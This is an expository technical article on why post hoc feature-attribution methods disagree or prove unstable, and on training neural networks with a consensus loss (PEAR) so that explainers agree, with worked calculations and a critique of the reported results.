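# Training neural networks so that post hoc explanations agree or stay stable

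## Why attributions disagree and why they change under small input changes

A feature attribution is a vector of scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much that feature influenced one prediction. For a model that rates loan applicants, the features might be income, age and past defaults. For an image classifier, they are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the image, often called a saliency map. Post hoc explainers, including the well-known methods LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compute attributions for a model that has already been trained. Data scientists use them to understand models and to explain predictions to customers and managers.

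Explainers have two well-documented faults. Different explainers often give different scores for the same prediction (a lack of agreement), and a single explainer can give very different scores for two nearly identical inputs (a lack of stability). Training on the task loss alone, called natural training, addresses neither fault because it rewards only correct predictions. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore changed how the network is trained. Some add a loss term that rewards agreement between explainers, and others penalise networks whose gradients are large or change quickly. Adversarial training, which aims to make networks resist inputs designed to cause errors, also gives more coherent saliency maps as a side effect. All of this work raises the question of whether attributions that agree or stay stable are also more faithful, meaning that they better reflect what the model's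 output depends on.

### Six explainers

Write $f(x)$ for the score that a model gives its predicted class at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and $\phi_i(x)$ for the attribution of feature $i$. The notation mostly follows a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The simplest explainer is the input gradient,

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

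which is the slope of the output in the direction of feature $i$. It can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, an example from the survey, the output climbs by about 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, yet the slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input,

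$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

and this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of $f$. (Some versions average absolute values, and then the identity fails.)

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of every feature, often all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to $x$ and multiplies by the distance covered:

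$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness that follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrated Gradients returns the full 0.993 on the levelled-off function above.

LIME and SHAP use no gradients. They switch features off in many combinations and record the output. Let $z$ be a mask of zeros and ones, and $h_x(z)$ the input in which every feature with $z_i = 0$ takes its baseline value. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs,

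$$\min_{\phi_0, \phi}\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f(h_x(z)) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi),$$

where $\pi_x$ gives more weight to masks close to the full input and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory. With $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $d$ features,

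$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change in output when feature $i$ is switched on, taken over all orders in which the features can be switched on. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ subsets, so practitioners mostly use an approximation, KernelSHAP. It uses a result from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which shows that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values if the weights $\pi_x$ take a particular form and the penalty is removed. LIME's own weights are chosen heuristically and do not have that form.

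### How often explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers. Of these, 22 almost always apply several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. They judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs. Almost none counted a difference in raw scores as disagreement, since 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different explainers are not comparable.

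Krishna and colleagues built six measures on these habits. Let $T_k(a)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest scores, by absolute value, in attribution $a$. Feature agreement is the overlap

$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both lists. Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same rank and sign. The remaining two measures apply to any chosen set of features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings, which ranges from $-1$ for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order.

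Disagreement is common by these measures, but its extent varies. The team trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and compared six explainers on it. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the rank correlation was negative on multiple test cases. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has twenty features. On a classifier of news topics, rank agreement over the top eleven words mostly stayed below 0.1. For images, the result depended on whether the explainers scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001. On the tabular data, the neural network gave similar or stronger disagreement than logistic regression, which hints that the choice of model affects disagreement. In a follow-up survey of practitioners,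 86% of responses described either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to choose.

### Two functions to check by hand

Take $f(x) = 2x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$. The gradient is $(4x_1, 3)$, which here is $(4,3)$. Integrated Gradients averages the slope $4\alpha$ over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and gets 2 for the first feature, so its attribution is $(2,3)$. The top feature is $x_1$ by the gradient and $x_2$ by Integrated Gradients. Feature agreement is 0 for $k=1$, and the rank correlation is $-1$. (For $k=2$ feature agreement is 1, but only because there are no other features.)

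The square causes the disagreement here. With $2x_1$ in its place, both explainers would return $(2,3)$. However, explainers can also disagree on a linear model. For $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, both give $(2,1)$ at $(1,1)$. At $(1,3)$ the gradient is still $(2,1)$, but Integrated Gradients gives $(2,3)$, so the top feature differs again.

| Explainer (baseline zero) | $2x_1^2+3x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | $2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | $2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,3)$ |
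|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| LIME, without penalty | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| SHAP | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

In the last column, the two pairs differ in units. The pair $(2,1)$ is the change in output per unit of each feature, and $(2,3)$ divides the output of 5 between the features.

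### Different approximations of the same model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit all six explainers into one formula. Each explainer replaces the model $f$ near the input $x$ by a linear function $g$, and picks the $g$ with the smallest expected error over some neighbourhood:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

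Here $\xi$ is random noise, $\mathcal{Z}$ is its distribution and $\ell$ measures the error. The weights of $g^*$ are the attribution. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and compares the gradients of $f$ and $g$. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result becomes the input gradient. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by one random number between 0 and 1 and also compares gradients. If that number stays close to 1, the result is gradient times input. LIME and KernelSHAP multiply the input by a random mask and compare the outputs of $f$ and $g$, but they draw the mask from different distributions.

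The formula accounts for both worked functions. On a curved function, explainers average the slope over different places and so find different slopes. On a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the slope is the same everywhere, so the result depends on whether the explainer adds noise or multiplies by it. Han and colleagues show that the additive methods return $w$ and the multiplicative ones return $w \odot x$, the product feature by feature. Integrated Gradients without its final multiplication by the input also returns $w$. LIME's result depends on how it is defined. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) defines it as a penalised regression on the perturbed inputs themselves, without masks, and on a linear model that version returns $w$ apart from some shrinkage. The split between additive and multiplicative methods also matches what Krishna and colleagues measured on COMPAS,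 where the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. In their text results, however, the gradient-based explainers correlated better with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

Curvature limits every method of this kind. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve in approximating $f$ over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation fits $f$ well on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least $d$. For a linear model $d$ is zero, so the bound is trivial. This gives some reason to think that explainers would disagree less about a network trained to be closer to linear, at least once they use the same units.

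The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of faithfulness. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from country data, altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best, but when they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

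One could object that methods that compute different things should not be expected to agree. Sarpong and Commey adopt the principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the explainers share a baseline, a path, a perturbation distribution and a definition of feature absence. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients alone gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$, and both answers are correct. The linear function above, $2x_1 + x_2$, is easy to understand from its formula, yet two explainers rank its features differently at $(1,3)$. Training would have to change the weights to make the rankings agree, and this would not make the model any clearer.

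Those who train for agreement have a practical answer to this objection. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) introduced the first loss of this kind in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. They grant that consensus adds no interpretability by itself, but value it as a sanity check, since the choice of explainer matters less when the explainers agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning against trusting a single explanation, but adds that explainers that agree closely can all be wrong. The objection seems right where the gap between explainers comes from units or baselines. It is weaker where the gap comes from curvature, because the disagreement then indicates that the model's slope at the input is a poor guide to its behaviour further away.

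### Instability under small input changes

Instability involves one explainer and two inputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, define the interpretation of an image as fragile if there is a second image which looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, but has a substantially different attribution. To find such an image they search for the change $\delta$ that solves

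$$\max_\delta\ D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label},$$

where $D$ measures how far two attributions differ and $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any one pixel. This is an attribution attack. Later work also uses such attacks inside the training loop.

The measures compare the attribution before and after the change. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that remain in the top $k$. Ghorbani and colleagues use it alongside Spearman's rank correlation. Kendall's $\tau$ is a common alternative to Spearman's correlation. It is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, $\tau$ equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the pairwise rank agreement from above. Max-sensitivity ignores ranks and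 is the largest distance $\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$ over all inputs $y$ within a given radius of $x$.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, on a pre-trained network. They first moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for the gradient, for Integrated Gradients and for a related method, DeepLIFT. Deliberate attacks changed the attribution maps far more. In one, the network still classified a picture as a trailer truck, but the high scores had moved to a cloud above the truck. The figure for random noise overstates the visible change, since neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without altering the map much. The paper's appendix reports that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

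The mathematics is short. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the features. It describes the input curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. In $2x_1^2 + 3x_2$ the only non-zero entry of $H$ is 4. At $x_1 = 0.76$ the gradient is $(3.04, 3)$ and at $x_1 = 0.74$ it is $(2.96, 3)$, so a step of 0.02 reverses the order of the features. A linear model has no curvature, and its gradient never changes. Integrated Gradients enjoys no such protection, because on $2x_1 + x_2$ its scores are $(2x_1, x_2)$, and with $x_1$ at 1 their order flips when $x_2$ passes 2.

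High dimension makes things worse. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model with a single non-linear unit, $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, and the change $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The relative change in each gradient score is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)},$$

and $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, tends to grow with the number of features even when the weights' overall length stays fixed. That fits their finding that the small images of CIFAR-10 resisted attack better than those of ImageNet. The example has a limit, though. All scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so their order survives; reordering takes at least two units with different weights. In deeper networks the direction that most disturbs the attribution can also be close to perpendicular to the one that most disturbs the prediction, and so a network may hold on to its label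 while its saliency map moves elsewhere.

The right remedy depends on whether the instability comes from the network or the explainer. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute it to the network. They argue that the gradient is correct at both inputs and changes because the network's slope changes, so they suggest training that constrains the network's non-linearity. Their results show that the explainer matters too, since Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than the gradient on the same network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that claiming stability without naming the explainer is like claiming statistical significance without naming the test. Evidence that a training method stabilises gradients therefore doesn't establish that it stabilises SHAP attributions.

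*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) separately measured two further kinds of variation that are easy to confuse with these faults. The first arises because LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad rely on random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ. The default sample sizes for LIME and KernelSHAP in Captum, a widely used software library, were too small for many of the models in the study. Using more samples fixes this without retraining. The second arises between networks that differ only in their initial weights. The study trained 100 such networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news texts. Those it kept were all within five percentage points of the best accuracy and made almost the same predictions, but in most cases their attributions varied widely. The data and the task loss therefore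 do not determine the attributions, which leaves some room to use an extra training term to select among networks of similar accuracy.

### The common training objective

Most of the methods in this field minimise a sum of two terms over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, R(\theta, x)\Big].$$

The task loss $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures the error on the correct label $y$. The explanation term $R$ might be the dissimilarity between two explainers' attributions at $x$, the size of the input gradient, or the distance between the attributions of $x$ and of a perturbed copy. The regularisation weight $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts. Adversarial training has no explanation term and changes only the inputs used to compute the task loss.

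Training by gradient descent needs the derivative of $R$ with respect to the weights. If $R$ is some function $r$ of the input gradient $u = \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial r}{\partial u_i}\, \frac{\partial^2 f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_i}.$$

A gradient attribution is already a first derivative, so its response to the weights is a second derivative. In practice, the software computes the input gradient with one backward pass and then differentiates through that pass. These mixed derivatives, taken with respect to both inputs and weights, do not vanish in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The second derivatives with respect to the inputs alone do vanish almost everywhere in these networks, and an attack on the gradient relies on them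 to find its direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed their attacks with softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU. With fixed masks and no penalty, LIME's scores are a linear function of the model's outputs, so first derivatives suffice, but each training example requires many evaluations of the network.

The first worked function, written as $f(x) = a x_1^2 + b x_2$ with trainable weights $a$ and $b$ that start at 2 and 3, shows what such a term does to a model. At $(1,1)$ the gradient is $(2a, b)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(a, b)$. If $R$ is the squared distance between the two, then $R = a^2$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $2a$, so each training step on $R$ alone makes $a$ smaller. The explainers agree perfectly once $a$ reaches zero, but the model then no longer uses $x_1$. Only the task loss keeps $a$ from shrinking to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between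 the task loss and $R$.

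## A loss that rewards agreement between two explainers

A consensus loss is a training term that falls as two explainers' attributions become more alike. Schwarzschild and colleagues used one in their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). Earlier researchers had trained networks to match attributions that people specified in advance, or had merged several explainers' scores into a new score without changing the network. PEAR has no target attribution. Any attribution satisfies the loss if both explainers return something close to it, so the loss does not measure whether that attribution is faithful.

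Schwarzschild and colleagues say they want developers to be able to set during training how much two explainers disagree, instead of discovering the disagreement after deployment. They take no side on whether post hoc explanations make models transparent.

### From two attributions to one loss

In each training step, the network computes a score, or logit, for each class as usual. The task loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The software then computes two attributions for the same prediction. The first, $a$, is the input gradient for the predicted class. The second, $b$, is the average of this gradient over points on a path leading to the input, as in Integrated Gradients.

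PEAR compares them with two correlations. Pearson correlation uses the raw scores:

$$p(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\|a - \bar a\|\,\|b - \bar b\|},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean of the scores in $a$. Spearman correlation, $s(a,b)$, applies the same formula to ranks. PEAR ranks the features by magnitude, so a score of $-0.9$ ranks above a score of 0.3. A mixing weight $\mu$ combines the two correlations into a consensus score $C$, which enters the loss with the regularisation weight $\lambda$:

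$$C = \mu\, s(a,b) + (1-\mu)\, p(a,b), \qquad L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, C.$$

Both weights lie between 0 and 1. Raising $\lambda$ also lowers the weight on the task loss, so task and agreement have equal weight at $\lambda = 0.5$, and agreement has three times the weight of the task at $\lambda = 0.75$.

Suppose that the gradient returns $a = (0.5, 0.3, -0.1)$ and Integrated Gradients returns $b = (0.4, 0.5, -0.2)$. Both have a mean of 0.233. The sum in the numerator is 0.207 and the denominator is 0.231, so the Pearson correlation is about 0.89. The magnitude ranks are $(1,2,3)$ and $(2,1,3)$. Two features differ by one place each, and the usual shortcut for rankings without ties gives

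$$s = 1 - \frac{6\,(1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2)}{3\,(3^2-1)} = 0.5 .$$

With $\mu = 0.75$, the value in most of the experiments, $C = 0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.893 = 0.598$. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.223, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss is

$$L = 0.5 \times 0.223 - 0.5 \times 0.598 = -0.188 .$$

Identical attributions would lower it to $-0.388$. (The loss can be negative, which does no harm. Replacing $-C$ by $1 - C$ makes it positive and leaves its derivatives unchanged.)

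With these numbers and $\lambda = 0.5$, raising $C$ from 0.598 to 1 offsets a rise of 0.402 in the cross-entropy, so the probability of the correct class could fall from 0.80 to 0.54 without changing the total loss. With two classes, the prediction would still be right. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the probability could fall to 0.24, and the prediction would be wrong. Some of the harm from training for consensus may therefore be lower confidence rather than extra errors. Schwarzschild and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't confirm this.

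### Why the loss contains two correlations

Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation of magnitude ranks can each miss a disagreement that matters to users. Suppose two explainers give $a = (3, 2, 1)$ and $b = (-1, -2, -3)$. The second vector is the first minus 4 in every place, and Pearson correlation is unaffected by such shifts, so it equals 1. Yet the most important feature for one explainer is the least important for the other, and all the signs differ. The magnitude-rank Spearman correlation is $-1$. For $(0.5, 0.3, -0.1)$ and $(-0.5, -0.3, 0.1)$, the magnitudes match exactly, so Spearman gives 1, but the explainers disagree about whether each feature pushes the prediction up or down. Here Pearson gives $-1$.

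Spearman correlation measures agreement in the order of the features and Pearson correlation responds to the signs of their scores, so a mixture of the two is a reasonable proxy for the disagreements that mattered to the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed. The proxy is imperfect because the loss treats all features equally, while a practitioner might look only at the top three. A squared distance between the attributions would be simpler, but explainers return scores on different scales, and multiplying all of an explainer's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the correlations.

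Schwarzschild and colleagues chose $\mu = 0.75$ by a coarse grid search and found that the best value varied with the dataset and the agreement measure. They show one trade-off curve on which the mixture does better than either correlation alone. This result supports allowing a mixture, though the developer then has a second number to tune.

### Ranks that have a derivative

Gradient descent can't train on the Spearman term directly because the term depends on ranks. As a score changes, its rank stays constant until the score passes a neighbour, and then the rank jumps. The derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. PEAR therefore uses soft ranks from *Torchsort*, which implements the method from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020).

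The method starts from a geometric description of ranking. Treat each ordering of the numbers $1, \dots, n$ as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The convex hull of these points is the permutahedron $\mathcal{P}$, which for three features is a flat hexagon. If $\theta$ holds the scores to be ranked, then the true ranks are the point $y$ in $\mathcal{P}$ that maximises $\langle y, -\theta \rangle$, since this pairs the largest score with rank 1. The maximum lies at a corner of $\mathcal{P}$. When two scores swap order, the solution jumps to another corner. Blondel and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the problem, which turns it into finding the nearest point of the permutahedron:

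$$r_\varepsilon(\theta) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}}\ \tfrac12 \left\| y + \theta/\varepsilon \right\|^2 .$$

The nearest point moves continuously with $\theta$ and may lie on an edge or in the interior. As the parameter $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the soft ranks approach the true ranks, and as it grows, they all approach the average rank. The soft ranks never reverse the order of the scores, although they may create ties.

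The documentation of *fast soft sort*, the code that accompanied the method, gives an example in which ranks count upwards from the smallest score. For the scores $(5, 1, 2)$ the true ranks are $(3, 1, 2)$, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ the soft ranks are $(3, 1.25, 1.75)$. The score 5 exceeds the next highest by 3, more than $\varepsilon$, so its rank stays exact. The scores 1 and 2 differ by less than $\varepsilon$, so their ranks move towards each other. When scores are this close, raising one raises its soft rank and lowers the other's, which provides the missing derivative.

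The formula has two extreme cases that bear on PEAR. If all gaps between neighbouring scores exceed $\varepsilon$, the soft ranks are exact, but their derivative is zero again. If all gaps are smaller than $\varepsilon$, the soft ranks are just a shifted and rescaled copy of the scores. The "Spearman" term then equals the Pearson correlation of the magnitudes and contains no rank information beyond that. The worked example passes through both cases:

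| $\varepsilon$ | Soft ranks of $\lvert a\rvert = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1)$ | Soft ranks of $\lvert b\rvert = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2)$ | Soft Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | (1, 2, 3) | (1.83, 1.17, 3) | 0.63 |
| 1 | (1.8, 2, 2.2) | (1.97, 1.87, 2.17) | 0.65 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the scores of the top two features of $b$ are close enough for training to act on them, while the ranks of $a$ have no derivative. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not report the $\varepsilon$ they used, so it is unclear how closely their Spearman term followed true ranks. That would also depend on the network, because multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies every attribution score by ten, which has the same effect on the soft ranks as dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten.

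Independent evidence suggests that soft ranks can raise true rank correlation. Blondel and colleagues trained linear models to predict rankings on 21 datasets, with and without a soft-rank layer. The layer improved the Spearman correlation, measured with true ranks, on 15 datasets, made little difference on 4 and reduced it on 2. Their main contribution was a fast algorithm, whose computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of scores. Speed hardly matters for a table with seven features, but it matters more for images. An older method that compares all pairs ran out of memory at a few thousand scores, which is the number of pixels in a small image. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) offers a smoother variant of the projection, which has derivatives of every order but cannot use the fast algorithm.

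### The formula as printed

The loss that Schwarzschild and colleagues printed adds $\lambda C$ to the task loss, whereas the one above subtracts it. Taken literally, the printed formula would reward disagreement, because minimising the sum pushes both correlations towards $-1$. In the worked example, it gives a loss of 0.411 for the two attributions and 0.612 for identical ones. The README of the released code, *pear xai*, contains no formula. But agreement increased with $\lambda$ in the experiments, so the training must have subtracted the correlations or used an equivalent such as $1 - C$.

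The printed correlations also divide by $\|a\|\,\|b\|$, the product of the original vectors' lengths, although the numerator subtracts the means. With that divisor, two identical rankings of seven features would score 0.2 instead of 1. This is presumably another slip in the notation, because the paper gives the range of both correlations as $-1$ to 1, and the sample code for Spearman correlation in *Torchsort* subtracts the mean before it divides.

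The scaling of Integrated Gradients affects the loss more. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe only the average gradient, without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. With that multiplication, the gradient and Integrated Gradients could disagree even on a linear network, as in the first section, and the loss would then favour weights that happen to suit the feature values. The results suggest that the experiments left out the multiplication. Before any consensus training, the two explainers ordered 87% of feature pairs the same way on one dataset. In the test with random features described below, Integrated Gradients also behaved like the plain gradient and very differently from gradient times input.

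The authors' reasons for choosing this pair fit that reading. The explainers must be differentiable for training, which favours gradient-based methods over LIME and SHAP. They also expected the pair to make the network more linear, because the easiest way to match the gradient at an input to the average gradient along a path is to keep the gradient constant along that path.

### Agreement and accuracy on three datasets

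The experiments use three tabular datasets from OpenML, a public repository. Bank Marketing has six features and 7,933 training examples, California Housing has seven and 15,475, and Electricity has seven and 28,855. The task in each is to predict which of two roughly equal-sized classes an example belongs to. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with three hidden layers of 100 units each. All agreement figures are measured on test data and averaged over several runs.

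On California Housing, consensus training at $\lambda = 0.5$ raised the pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients from 87% to 96%. Seven features form 21 pairs, so roughly two more pairs per input were in the same order. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which appears in the loss, rose more, from 56% to 79% (Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.12 to 0.58). Two random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs, so the initial 56% was barely above chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues report improvements for all pairs of the six explainers and on all six agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues.

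The gain in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME is more informative than a high score for the trained pair, which might reflect only a peculiarity of those two formulas. LIME uses no gradients, so it could hardly come to agree with SmoothGrad unless the function the network computes had changed more broadly. SmoothGrad is less independent of the loss, because it averages the gradients that the loss acts on.

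Accuracy generally falls as $\lambda$ rises. The table gives test accuracy in percent at $\mu = 0.75$ and includes logistic regression, a linear classifier, for comparison.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
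| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy falls by 0.1 points on Bank Marketing, 1.7 on California Housing and 1.2 on Electricity. Schwarzschild and colleagues also plot accuracy against the agreement between LIME and SHAP for a range of $\lambda$. On all three datasets, larger values of $\lambda$ increase agreement and reduce accuracy, so a developer can pick a point on the curve. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't claim that the curve is the best possible one.

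They call a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats logistic regression. That is a sensible minimum, because anyone willing to accept linear accuracy could use a linear model and read its weights directly. But it is lenient, and it hides how different the datasets are. The neural network's accuracy advantage over the linear model is 3.3 points on California Housing and 8.0 on Electricity. At $\lambda = 0.5$, consensus training loses half of this advantage on California Housing, about 15% on Electricity and 1% on Bank Marketing. At $\lambda = 0.75$, it loses 72% on California Housing. The headline result on agreement comes from California Housing, where the network lost the largest share of its advantage.

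With other values of $\mu$, accuracy can fall below that of logistic regression. This happened on California Housing, where accuracy was 80.3% with Pearson correlation alone ($\mu = 0$) and $\lambda = 0.5$. On Electricity, the same setting gave 81.5%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Evidently, $\mu$ has to be tuned for each dataset.

Networks with $\lambda$ of 0 or 0.25 trained for 30 passes over the data, while those with higher values trained for 50. The consensus networks therefore had more time to reach their accuracy, and longer training could in principle explain some of the change in agreement. This effect is probably small compared with the jump from 56% to 79%, but a natural network trained for 50 passes would have been a better control.

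XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, performs well on tables like these and already shows strong agreement between explainers. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks that exceeded its agreement in some cases, but they don't base their argument on this. They are interested in a loss for neural networks, and they concede that few data scientists would choose a multilayer perceptron for such data.

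### Random features in the top five

Explainers could also agree because their explanations have become uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones unrelated to the label. They trained networks on the enlarged data and counted how often each explainer put at least one random feature among its top five. An explainer that ranked features at random would do so for more than 98% of inputs. The table gives the percentage of inputs with a random feature in the top five, first for natural training and then for $\lambda = 0.5$.

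| Explainer | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Input gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

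Of the 18 percentages, 12 went down, one stayed at zero and five went up. The authors conclude that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations. However, all five increases are on California Housing, where the percentage for SHAP more than doubled. This is also the dataset where consensus training removed the largest share of the network's advantage over logistic regression. It is unknown whether the two facts have a common cause.

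The largest improvement is SmoothGrad's on Bank Marketing, from 43.1% to 0.1%. The plain gradient's figure was only 1.1% on the same naturally trained networks, so the noise that SmoothGrad adds must have given the random features their scores. A plausible explanation is that the noise moves the input into regions with little training data, where natural training constrains the slope only weakly. A straighter function would be less likely to have odd slopes there. No experiment isolates this mechanism.

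Gradient times input did badly both before and after consensus training. Multiplying by the feature's value probably explains most of the poor results, because a useful feature with a value close to zero gets almost no score, and a random feature with a small slope and a large value can score higher. Consensus training cannot remove this effect, because it comes from the explainer's formula. The low figures for Integrated Gradients are hard to reconcile with a version that includes the same multiplication, which is the second reason to think the experiments used the average gradient.

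The test gives good evidence about whether the attributions have become noise, but much less about whether they are correct. A random feature enters the top five only if it outranks the fifth-highest genuine feature, so the order among the genuine features doesn't affect the count. An explainer that always ranked the genuine features above the random ones, in the same order for every input and regardless of what the network did, would get a perfect score of 0%. Bank Marketing has six genuine features and the other datasets have seven, so a network could stop using one on Bank Marketing, or two on the others, and still have enough to fill the top five.

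A random feature in the top five isn't always the explainer's error. A network can overfit and come to depend on a random column, and a faithful explainer should then report it. Separating the two cases would require altering the random features and measuring how much the network's output changes, but the published test only counts ranks.

### Linearity and weight decay

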